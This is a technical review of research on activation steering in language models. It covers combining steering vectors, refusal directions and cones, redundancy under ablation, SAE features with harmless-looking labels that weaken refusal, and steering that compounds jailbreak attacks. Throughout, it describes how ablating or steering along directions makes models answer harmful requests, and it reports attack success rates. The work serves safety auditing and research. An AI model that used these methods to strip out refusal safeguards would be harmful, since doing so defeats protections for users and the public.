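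When Subbiah and colleagues combined two vectors for writing traits, the effects weakened by at least 15% with every way of combining them, and one trait often dominated. Unequal vector lengths could be one cause. *ORBIT* shows that vectors for different traits vary a lot in length and that the trait with the longest vector changes from layer to layer, so one vector can dominate the sum. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Subbiah and colleagues saw more dominance when they gave the vectors equal lengths.

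Comparing a mixture with its component vectors can also mislead if their lengths differ. In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) mixed a vector for Steven Spielberg's optimistic storytelling with one for Martin Scorsese's darker style. At high strength, mixtures produced more fluent text than either vector alone. The researchers attribute this to mixtures being shorter and so disturbing the model less. The two vectors each have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.29, so an equal mixture has a length of only 0.80. They also found that when the mixture was three quarters Scorsese, a classifier still gave a 97% probability that the text was in Spielberg's style. The researchers interpret this as Spielberg's style suppressing Scorsese's, but the Scorsese vector alone only lowered that probability to 49%, so it may just have been weak.

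Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* that even a vector built from a single contrast can contain components that work against each other.

### Preserved effects and the role of right angles

The September 2026 experiments by Kang and colleagues are more encouraging for people who want to combine vectors, and more worrying for developers who rely on refusal. The team built vectors that changed the output language, shortened answers or suppressed refusal in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of the success rates for its attributes and the relevance of the answers, which is low if any one of these is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give about 0.25.

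On average, combining a language vector with the refusal-suppressing vector worked better than a prompt that asked for both effects in all four models. Adding the brevity vector as well also beat prompting, in a test the researchers call exploratory. Language and brevity without refusal suppression generally did worse than prompting. Prompting is a weak baseline when refusal is involved, because the models often refused the prompts, so beating it shows that the combined vectors still worked but not that they kept their full strength. Comparing the combination with the language vector alone is more informative. In one of the four models, adding the refusal-suppressing vector lowered the score for only two languages, German and Russian.

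When a vector that suppresses refusal is combined with one that changes the output language, each keeps the effect it has alone, so the model gives harmful answers in the other language.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the vectors combined well because they were almost at right angles. This makes sense at the point where the vectors are added, because a second vector at right angles to the first doesn't undo it. They also note that the vectors for language and brevity, which combined less well, overlapped slightly in later layers.

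The explanation, which the researchers present only as a conjecture, has several weaknesses. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to orthogonal. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.016. We would therefore expect most pairs to be nearly orthogonal, including those that combine badly. The overlap between language and brevity also appeared mainly at layers where the researchers added neither vector. More fundamentally, even if two directions are orthogonal at one layer, later layers can still combine their effects, as the threshold neuron did in the earlier example.

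A larger experiment separates the directions from the strengths. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions in nine models. They replaced the constant steering strength with a gate, a small trained function that sets the strength at each layer from the current activation h:

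α = w·h + b

Here w is a trained list of weights and b is a trained constant. All the methods below used the same directions, which stayed fixed.

| How the strengths were set | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One constant strength per attribute | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately for each attribute | 64.8 |
| First gate kept fixed, second trained alongside it | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

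A prompt asking for both attributes scored 72.4. The directions were nearly orthogonal throughout, so their angles can't explain a 33-point difference. Gates trained separately did worse because each one received activations that the other vector had already changed, which never happened during its training.

In Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers compared the length of the combined steering vector with the sum of the separate vectors' lengths. The ratio was 0.74 for constant strengths and 0.79 for jointly trained gates. Two vectors of equal length at right angles would give 0.71, so the vectors were not cancelling each other much, even where steering worked poorly. The problem more likely lies in what the model computes from the combined vector.

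This does not overturn the result of Kang and colleagues, who chose one layer for each vector, whereas the gated experiments applied constant strengths at every layer. The high scores also don't show that the directions combine naturally. Gurgurov and colleagues trained the joint gates on text that already had both attributes, so the gates learned how to make them coexist. Someone with white-box access can train gates the same way, so failure with constant strengths is weak evidence that two effects are incompatible.

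### The search for new behaviour

New behaviour matters most for audits of single features. To demonstrate it directly, an experiment would have to show that steering along two or more directions together produces a coherent, unsafe behaviour that steering equally strongly along any one of them does not. None of the experiments above shows this, and a search of the literature up to December 2026 found no others that do.

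Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report the closest result in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They chose three SAE features in Qwen3-1.7B that were active when the model discussed minds, wonder or its own nature as an AI. They then steered along the features one at a time and together while the model did tasks such as writing a soup recipe or explaining how to change a tyre.

Their results show how easily the effect of total strength can be mistaken for a joint effect. When they amplified all three features, 89% of the answers to three practical questions contained philosophical vocabulary, compared with 0% when they amplified one feature by the same amount. But the combined push was almost twice as strong. When they pushed the single feature about as hard as the combination, the figure rose to 56%. The text was very repetitive in both cases.

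Suppressing the features gave a more distinctive result. (Here, suppressing a feature means subtracting a fixed amount along its direction.) Suppressing any one of them moderately left the practical answers intact. Suppressing all three by the same amount sometimes produced text that kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. The researchers compared this with several other interventions:

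| Intervention | Completions with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| All three features | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| One of the features, with similar total distortion | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions, with similar total distortion | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The combination clearly had an effect that random directions and other sets of features did not. The evidence that it did more than one feature pushed equally hard is weaker, because the comparison is seven cases against one and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The pattern held only partly elsewhere. In Llama-3.1 8B, suppressing three features broke up 20.8% of the practical answers, and suppressing one feature about equally hard broke up 12.5%. With 24 answers in each group, that difference could easily be chance. When the researchers amplified the features instead, the combination reduced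 the variety of words much more than the single feature did.

This is evidence that several directions can together support an ability even when no single one is necessary for it. However, the model lost the ability to write sensible recipes, rather than gaining a harmful ability or starting to pursue a different aim. All three features were also at the same layer, so their sum is itself a single vector.

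The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence than it may seem, because few of these experiments could have found one. Zeng and colleagues scored each pair only on its two named traits, and Kang and colleagues scored the attributes they steered for and the relevance of the answers. If one of those pairs had also made a model more deceptive, the scores would not have shown it.

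## Safeguards that rest on several directions

In the recipe experiment, suppressing three features together sometimes ruined text that suppressing any one of them did not. Refusal could be redundant in the same way. If several directions are each enough to make a model refuse, the model will still refuse after one of them is removed. A researcher who removes directions one at a time may then wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

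### Either-or safeguards

Suppose the later layers of two models respond to an activation's extents along two orthogonal directions, u and v. A harmful request produces an extent of 2 along each direction, and a harmless request produces 0. The first model refuses if either extent is above 1, and the second refuses only if both are.

| Request and intervention | Model that needs either extent | Model that needs both |
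|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no change | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, ablate u | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmful, ablate v | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmful, ablate both | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless, no change | Answers | Answers |
| Harmless, add 2 along u | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, add 2 along v | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, add 2 along both | Refuses | Refuses |

In the either-or model, ablating u or v alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the refusal. If an answer counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the results of ablating neither, u, v and both are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the interaction is 1. Redundancy is therefore an interaction between removals, and single additions reveal the directions that single ablations miss. In the model that needs both directions, the interaction is between additions, because pushing along u and v together produces a behaviour that neither push produces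 alone. Single additions therefore miss the directions in this model, where ablating either one is enough to reveal it.

A backup can also stay inactive until something else fails. Suppose a harmful request normally produces an extent of 2 along u and 0 along v, but a later layer writes 2 along v whenever the extent along u is missing. Looking at the unmodified model's activations would not reveal v. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), found "hydra" features for refusal that behave this way, staying dormant unless an experimenter suppresses earlier features.

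In real results, the attack success rate usually climbs gradually as experimenters ablate more directions, rather than following the pattern 0, 0, 0 and 1. Redundancy is only one possible reason, because different requests may depend on different directions. If 50 of 100 harmful requests trigger refusal only through u and the other 50 only through v, there is no redundancy and the effects add exactly. Ablating either direction yields 50 answers, and ablating both yields 100.

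The experimenter may also have estimated the direction badly. If the estimate has a cosine of c with the direction the model uses, ablating the estimate leaves 1 − c² of the activation's original component along the model's direction (assuming the activation has no other component along the estimate). With c = 0.8, 36% remains, which may be enough to trigger refusal. Ablating a second estimate may then remove the rest, even though the model used only one direction.

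### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They required each direction to pass two tests. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction passes. A refusal cone of dimension N contains all the directions of the form

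λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The coefficients can't be negative because pushing backwards along a refusal direction works against refusal. A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. A five-dimensional one covers only 1/32 of the directions in the space that its five vectors span.

The researchers trained cones in seven chat models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. To test a cone, they drew 256 random directions from it and ablated each one separately. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but the weakest directions became less effective as the dimension grew. In Gemma 2 2B, their effectiveness dropped sharply at five dimensions, and the researchers suggest that this model doesn't support a cone that large. Because the decline is gradual, five is a rough upper limit rather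 than a count of the directions that refusal uses.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the decline was slower in larger models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more distinct refusal directions because their activations are longer, with 5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only one family, and its larger models differ from the smaller ones in more than activation length.

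Many different single removals can disable refusal, so a five-dimensional cone is closer to the opposite of fivefold redundancy. The researchers ablated each direction alone, and for most directions the model stopped refusing. In an either-or safeguard, where any one direction is enough to sustain refusal, ablating one would have done nothing.

In the same experiments, ablating the difference-in-means direction alone raised attack success rates from less than 10% to between 53% and 80% in the seven models. Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it. Adding nearly any of the directions made the Qwen2.5 models refuse harmless requests, even in the higher-dimensional cones where ablating many of them no longer suppressed refusal well.

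Some evidence suggests that different directions in a cone work on different requests. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers sampled several directions from a four-dimensional cone and counted a request as answered if ablating any one of them got the model to answer. This got more requests answered than ablating a single direction and randomly sampling the same number of replies, when there were few tries. With many tries, chance variation between replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

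### Orthogonal but not independent

Removing any one of several orthogonal directions can disable refusal, partly because the directions affect each other in later layers. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along u and 1 along v, and the next layer adds the component along u to the one along v, raising it to 3. Ablating u before that layer doesn't change the component along v directly, but it leaves the layer nothing to add, so the component stays at 1.

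Wollschläger and colleagues looked for this effect in 128 harmful requests. They ablated the difference-in-means direction and tracked the cosine between the activations and another refusal direction at right angles to it. The cosine changed in later layers, and the same thing happened when they swapped the two directions. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions u and v meet it if, at every layer ℓ,

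cos(h(ℓ), v) = cos(h(ℓ) with u ablated, v)

and the same holds with u and v exchanged. In words, ablating either direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations.

They then trained refusal directions with a penalty for breaking this condition, so the directions meet it approximately. Each new direction had to be independent of the difference-in-means direction and of all the directions found before it. The first had an attack success rate of about 36%, and later ones tended to have lower rates, though still much higher than those of random directions.

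In Gemma 2 2B, the team also ablated several of these independent directions together. The attack success rate rose with each added direction. With four or more, it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction alone, though further gains were smaller. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement, so removing more directions wasn't enough in itself.

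This is good evidence that more than one direction contributes to refusal in this model, but weaker evidence that the directions are redundant. Removing the single difference-in-means direction already gave a success rate of 79%, so the safeguard did not hold without it, and removing four weaker directions together did only somewhat better. We would also expect a steady climb if different requests depended on different directions.

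Wollschläger and colleagues go further and conclude that the directions belong to distinct mechanisms, but their condition doesn't guarantee this. If u and v both fed a threshold neuron like the one in the earlier example, ablating u would leave the extent along v unchanged, so the directions would count as independent despite feeding the same decision. The researchers also trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they say may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. And the condition excludes dormant backups, because a backup gets stronger when something else is ablated, and the training penalised such changes.

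*SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that ablating several related directions suppressed refusal more effectively than ablating one.

### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

Models refuse requests for many reasons other than harm. A question may be incomplete, require abilities the model lacks, or make sense only for a person with a body and a past. Joad and colleagues collected eleven sets of prompts, each calling for a different kind of refusal, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to zero. Sampling noise can't explain the differences, because repeated estimates of the same direction usually had cosines above 0.95.

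Adding any of the eleven directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At the main strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the benign ones. Joad and colleagues liken this to a single knob that turns refusal up or down.

The directions' results at lower strengths are a better test than that comparison, since any two directions look alike once a model refuses nearly everything. At some strength, each of five directions made Gemma refuse 65% to 69% of benign requests and 95% to 100% of the requests it should refuse. These directions came from hate speech, crime, unsupported requests, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They needed different strengths to reach those rates, but the trade-off was very similar. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which hardly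 changed how often another model, Qwen 7B, refused.

Steering did change the wording of the refusals. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all 25 of its replies cited its own limitations. When they steered it along the direction for professional advice, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The differences were less clear in Llama 3 8B.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues argue that a small set of SAE features common to all eleven kinds of refusal determines whether the model refuses, while more specialised features shape how it refuses. For each kind, they list the 1,000 features that best separate refused from answered prompts, and nearly 90% of each list is common to all eleven. This may overstate the overlap, because so few SAE features are active on any one token that lists this long probably include many that barely respond to either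 type of prompt.

The effects of ablation were less uniform. In Gemma, ablating one direction built from safety prompts removed 96% of refusals on content-policy grounds, but only 25% of refusals of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported, or that treated the model as a person. The gap was smaller in Qwen (92% and 76%) and in Llama (65% and 53%). *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that one direction is enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but that ablating such directions does little to suppress refusals in other contexts.

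*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless one. The activations vary over more dimensions in over-refusal, but variation along a dimension does not necessarily influence the reply.

Joad and colleagues' detailed results don't support their claim that a direction built from a mixture of all eleven kinds removes 70% to 87% of refusals, which they take as further evidence of a shared core. Those figures match the results for the best of several ways of building a direction in each model, and in Qwen the best direction used prompts from only one dataset. Equal mixtures of the eleven kinds removed just 27% to 46% of refusals on average.

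Those detailed results also show that the effect of removing a direction depends heavily on how the direction is estimated. In Gemma, removing one direction eliminated 1.8% of refusals, while removing another from the same safety dataset eliminated 75.8%. An experimenter who had tried only the first might have concluded that refusal in Gemma persists when any single direction is removed.

### Do the accounts conflict?

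The steering results of Joad and colleagues don't contradict refusal cones on the main point, because addition tests what is enough to cause a refusal, while ablation tests what refusal depends on. In the either-or model, adding u has the same effect as adding v, so refusal seems to have one control, but removing refusal requires ablating both. Refusal that seems to have a single control under addition may therefore depend on one direction or several.

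Two directions can be far apart in one layer and still push later layers towards the same result, and a single direction can contribute to more than one process. Geometry therefore also doesn't show how many separate processes a safeguard relies on.

Studies disagree about how much the additional directions matter when an ordinary chat model refuses a harmful request. The joint ablations in Gemma 2 2B and the work of Piras and colleagues suggest that they matter somewhat. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found no meaningful benefit from taking them into account. It studies steering vectors for other traits that weaken refusal as a side effect, and repairs them by removing their component along refusal. Removing the component along one direction was enough to bring the attack success rate below that of the unsteered model in most settings. Removing components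 along more directions mainly damaged the intended trait.

In these chat models, one direction probably mostly controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, with several others having weaker effects. Refusals for other reasons seem to depend partly on different directions. If so, much of what Arditi and colleagues claimed in 2024 holds, but only for refusals of harmful requests.

### Hundreds of vectors with one effect

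In 2024, an experiment with a small chat model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, seemed to reveal extensive redundancy. It started from a steering vector that made the model reply in computer code, whatever the question. An optimiser then searched for other vectors that would produce the same activations in a later layer, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. About 800 of them still made the model write code, in a space of only 2,048 dimensions.

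All these vectors might share a small component along one "true" code direction, but the maximum size of that component shrinks as the number of vectors grows. The squared cosines between orthogonal unit vectors and any fixed direction add up to at most 1, so if each cosine is at least c, there can be at most 1/c² vectors. With c = 0.3 the limit is 11, and for 800 vectors c can't be more than about 0.035.

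That doesn't rule out a single direction, because a long vector can reach far enough along a direction to have an effect even if its cosine with that direction is tiny. For example, the threshold neuron that summed the extents along 100 orthogonal directions responds to their diagonal. Each direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with that diagonal, but a long enough push along any of them activates the neuron. The vectors in the experiment were long, with a length of 7 for the original and up to about 20 for the later ones. The later vectors that the experimenter shortened to 7 no longer had any effect.

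A vector's effect evidently depends on its overall length as well as how far it extends along the code direction. The effect therefore isn't linear, and the simplest version of this explanation fails. If 20 vectors each extend 0.7 along the code direction, their average does too. If only that mattered, the average should have produced code, but the model gave its usual refusal to the test question, which asked for something dangerous. The average is much shorter than the separate vectors, and averages of the code vectors did produce code once the experimenter scaled them back up.

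More likely, the layers in between turn many different inputs into similar outputs. In a follow-up check, different code vectors produced very similar activations in the later layer. This was to be expected, since the optimiser had selected the vectors for that property.

The experiment shows that adding any of many vectors can make the model write code, but not that the model uses all of these directions when it writes code normally. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point from tests of five traits in two models. Very different vectors, including orthogonal ones, had equivalent effects on behaviour, so a steering vector's effect alone doesn't show that it represents a particular concept. For the same reason, counting the vectors that can induce refusal doesn't show how many directions a safeguard rests on.

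### Reasoning models and larger models

The strongest signs that ablating a single direction can fail come from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four of them, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They generated up to five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and up to five replies from each chain. Replies that shared a chain agreed much more than replies that shared only a prompt, so the chain of thought partly determined whether a model refused. Ablating a single refusal direction increased harmful answers in all four models, but it worked less reliably than in chat models and typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%.

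In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the activations from the effect of the written reasoning. They used 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused and counted how often it stopped refusing:

| | Original reasoning | Reasoning written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering during the reply | 0% | 48% |
| Steering during the reply | 39% | 94% |

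Steering the reply and replacing the reasoning each partly worked alone. Their separate effects sum to 87%, so the interaction is only 7 percentage points. In a pure either-or safeguard, both separate effects would have been zero. The original reasoning does support refusal, though, because removing it without replacing it increased the share of refusals that steering reversed from 39% to 70%. Part of the safeguard is therefore in text the model has already written, which changing the activations during the reply can't remove. The experiment covers one model and measures willingness to answer, not the usefulness of the answers.

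Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablated increasing numbers of directions in four Qwen3 reasoning models and in Qwen2.5 7B, which doesn't write out its reasoning. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Unmodified | One direction | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
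| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Of these results, the one for Qwen3 8B is the closest to redundancy. Ablating one direction had little effect, while ablating three had a large effect. A bad estimate of the single direction is a less likely explanation here than in Gemma, because three other ways of finding one also gave success rates of only 2% to 23%. General damage to the model is also an unlikely explanation, since ablating up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal and the model kept its score on a test of general knowledge.

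When the same directions were added to harmless requests, only the leading one clearly induced refusal in Qwen3 8B. The second did so on some requests but soon produced gibberish, and the other three had little or no effect. This doesn't fit a simple either-or safeguard, in which each direction would induce refusal by itself. Winninger doesn't know whether the mismatch comes from an error in the implementation or from a misunderstanding of how the model represents refusal. The mismatch doesn't necessarily contradict the results for cones, where nearly every direction induced refusal, because Wollschläger and colleagues had trained their directions to do so.

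Model size can't be the only reason that some models in the table seem to spread refusal over more directions than others. In experiments by Wollschläger and colleagues, ablating one direction had a success rate of 76% in Qwen2.5 14B. Another study found a rate of only 6% in Qwen3 14B, which is the same size. The two studies used different requests and judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Written reasoning and newer safety training are plausible causes, but no experiment has yet separated them.

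It is also unclear why Qwen3 14B still refuses after five ablations. There may be more directions to find, the method may have found the wrong ones, or the chain of thought may restore refusal. The ablations also lowered the model's general-knowledge score, which Winninger can't explain.

Evidence about larger models is limited. Arditi and colleagues tested single directions in chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, but Winninger, like Wollschläger and colleagues, tested several directions only in models with up to 14 billion. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more, which they say may have more redundant internal circuitry.

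## Harmless-looking directions that weaken refusal

Researchers found all the directions in the refusal experiments by searching for refusal, but directions found for quite different purposes can also weaken it. An auditor who relied on labels would probably approve these directions, because an SAE feature's label usually describes when the feature is active, which is a poor guide to what amplifying it does.

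### Labels and effects

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separately measures what activates a feature and how amplifying it changes the output, for 6,800 features in two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, the paper lists the 20 tokens that the feature's direction most favours when converted directly into token scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a listed token after a neutral opening. Features rarely scored high on both. Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and those with high output scores were more common in later layers. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

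One feature, for example, responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, though the passages that activated it did not suggest hair.

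*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found in steering tests that the usual labels fail to capture how features affect the output. Descriptions that drew on both inputs and outputs worked best.

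Better labels would only partly help a safety audit. An auditor who knows that a feature makes a model talk about hair still has to test whether the model will refuse harmful requests while the feature is amplified.

### A thousand features and a hundred harmful requests

In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues steered models with 3 to 70 billion parameters along random directions. They also steered Llama-3.1 8B along 1,000 features from a public SAE. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests in ten categories, none of which the models answered without steering. The results here are from the considerably revised version of February 2026.

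A second language model judged the replies and counted anything incoherent or repetitive as safe. The researchers checked 100 replies it had judged harmful and agreed with 94 of its judgments. Steering lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by less than 1%. The replies judged harmful were therefore mostly coherent, harmful answers from a model that still worked.

In Llama-3.1 8B, steering along a random direction and steering along an SAE feature each produced harmful answers to 4.6% of requests on average. The researchers also report that features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did, but this difference does not appear in the averages over all 100 requests.

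Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model answer at least one of the 100 requests. If every feature had a 4.6% chance of success on each request, about 99% would do so by luck alone. The differences between features are more informative. The strongest feature made the model answer 35 requests, while 183 features made it answer none.

The later version's text gives 353 as the number of features that broke refusal on five or more requests, but a caption gives 668. The first version also gave 668, but it reported average compliance of 11% under feature steering, so the caption is probably a leftover. The lower figure is also close to the number of random directions that broke refusal on five or more requests, which was 387.

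One of the features most effective at weakening refusal was labeled "brand identity", which would not have worried a reviewer. When the researchers used a public steering service to steer the model with this feature, it gave harmful answers, often opening with a disclaimer or framing them as fiction.

A feature's success at weakening refusal on one category of request predicted little about its success on another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that developers can't filter out dangerous features by testing each one on a few requests. This is true of the weaker features. A feature that gets the model to comply with 5 of the 100 requests has a 58% chance of passing a test on ten requests chosen at random from the 100. But the same test would catch the strongest feature about 99% of the time.

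The researchers also found that merging individually weak directions produced, on average across models, about four times the compliance that random directions did. Any check that tests a list of directions one at a time can therefore miss the effect of combining them. But the merged direction is itself a single vector, so the result doesn't show that any behaviour is impossible to produce with one vector.

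### Overlap with the refusal direction

These vectors may simply happen to point partly against refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found strong support for this explanation in other vectors. They built difference-in-means vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and a survival instinct, in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from the same benchmark as Korznikov and colleagues, both in plain form and with two simple jailbreak templates (standard wording meant to get a request past a model's safety training).

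Steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. A trait's meaning did not reliably predict its effect. For instance, steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more often, even when the request was harmless. The cosine between a vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. Under one of the templates, it accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in every model except the smallest, where it accounted for almost none. Each of these figures is based on only nine vectors.

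The researchers then removed the component along the refusal direction from each vector before adding it. In the five larger models, this typically shrank the effect on safety by only 15% to 25%, which suggests that overlap with the refusal direction was not the whole cause. In Qwen2.5 14B under the same template, for example, the average change in attack success fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

Korznikov and colleagues found even less evidence of overlap. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, not much above the roughly 0.016 typical of unrelated directions in a space of that size.

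Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of vectors. Some of the trait vectors pointed with refusal and others against it, so differences in overlap could explain differences in effect. The SAE features hardly overlapped with refusal at all, so overlap couldn't separate the strong ones from the weak. Both results can be right, but then something else must explain why the features worked. There are several candidates:

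- **A small overlap, multiplied by a strong push.** Even with a tiny cosine, a long vector moves the activation some way along refusal. But then the most harmful features should all push in the same direction along it. Of the seven strongest, four have slightly positive cosines and three slightly negative ones.
- **Overlap with other refusal directions.** Li and colleagues suggest this as one reason why so much of the effect survived in their experiment. It is less convincing for random vectors. Even if refusal used five directions, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions would typically have only about 3.5% of its length in the space they span.
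- **Dilution.** A long vector shrinks the share of everything already in the activation. A push at right angles to refusal and as long as the activation itself would cut refusal's share by 29%. But dilution alone would make almost every direction break the same few borderline requests, and the features broke anywhere from none to 35.
- **Changes in later layers.** A vector with no component along refusal where it enters can still alter that component further on. Both teams suggest something like this, and it is compatible with all their results.

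The last explanation seems the most likely to me on this evidence, but it is also the hardest to refute.

Testing it would require steering along these features and tracking the refusal component through the later layers, which neither team reports doing.

### Steering combined with jailbreak prompts

On plain requests, the trait vectors usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The largest changes came when Li and colleagues combined steering with a jailbreak template. Some of this difference may come from measuring change in percentage points. The same increase in log-odds that raises a success rate from 4% to 16% would raise it from 30% to 66% if a template had already weakened refusal.

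In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied the combination in a setting where the developer steers a model to make it more useful and the attacker can only send it prompts. The researchers built one vector to reduce refusals of harmless requests and another to make the model reply in JSON, a format for structured data. Both worked as intended in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama-2 7B, for example, the share of valid JSON replies rose from 61% to 74%.

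Both vectors also made the models less safe on 400 harmful requests. With the first, Llama-3 8B answered 38.5% of them, up from 2%. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers made that vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies and reversing the refusal direction. The JSON vector is a better example of a harmless-looking direction. These are its results in Llama-2 7B, with and without an automated attack that rewrites each request:

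| | Plain requests | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 77% |
| JSON steering | 11.5% | 88.75% |

Here the effects of steering and the attack add, although Xiong and colleagues describe steering as a "force multiplier" for attacks. The sum of the two effects is 88.5%, within about a quarter of a percentage point of the joint rate. If steering and the attack had each had an independent chance of overcoming a refusal, the joint rate would have been about 80%. Tests with two other attacks used only 50 requests each. JSON steering raised the number of successes from 5 to 7 with one and from 10 to 13 with the other, which could easily be chance.

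The researchers attribute the JSON result to safety training mainly affecting the first few words of a reply, which is where steering changed the model's predictions most. A reply that opens with a JSON bracket skips the place where an apology would usually go, and the model then continues from that opening. They also found that steering moved the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. This evidence is weaker because they counted how many crossed a boundary in a two-dimensional plot, and such plots distort distances.

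Ordinary safety checks can miss this kind of damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé steered four models to reduce over-refusal. They checked whether each model kept its general abilities, still refused plain harmful requests, and still refused them when they came with jailbreak prompts. For the last check, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak prompts. The table gives safety scores out of 100 before and after steering with a difference-in-means vector, which they built from examples that included refusals of harmful requests.

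| Model | Plain harmful requests | With jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

General abilities held up well with nearly all of the five steering methods Goyal and Daumé tried. A developer who stopped after the first two checks would have considered most of these models safe. But Goyal and Daumé had chosen the steering strength partly to preserve refusal of plain harmful requests, so good results on the second check partly reflect that choice.

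One of the five methods ablates an over-refusal direction after making it orthogonal to the direction for genuine refusal. Safety under jailbreak prompts still fell by 9 to 25 points. As in the experiment by Li and colleagues, removing the overlap with one refusal direction did not prevent the harm.

Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreak prompts make the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones. If so, steering that encourages the model to answer harmless-looking requests would also encourage it to answer these harmful ones. Their activation plots fit this account, though they show only the two dimensions with the most variation.

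### Meaning or disruption

These results could come about in two quite different ways. A vector might weaken refusal because of what it represents, or because any push of that size upsets the model. The distinction matters for an audit. If meaning is responsible, better descriptions of features would help to find the dangerous ones. If disruption is responsible, descriptions are largely beside the point, and the auditor should worry about how hard anyone can push the model in any direction. Several comparisons can help to tell the two apart:

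| Comparison | If meaning is responsible | If disruption is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of the same length | Weaker effect | Similar effect |
| The same vector reversed | Opposite effect | Similar effect |
| Other kinds of harmful request | Consistent effect | Scattered successes |
| Directions that disturb the model more | No stronger effect | Stronger effect |

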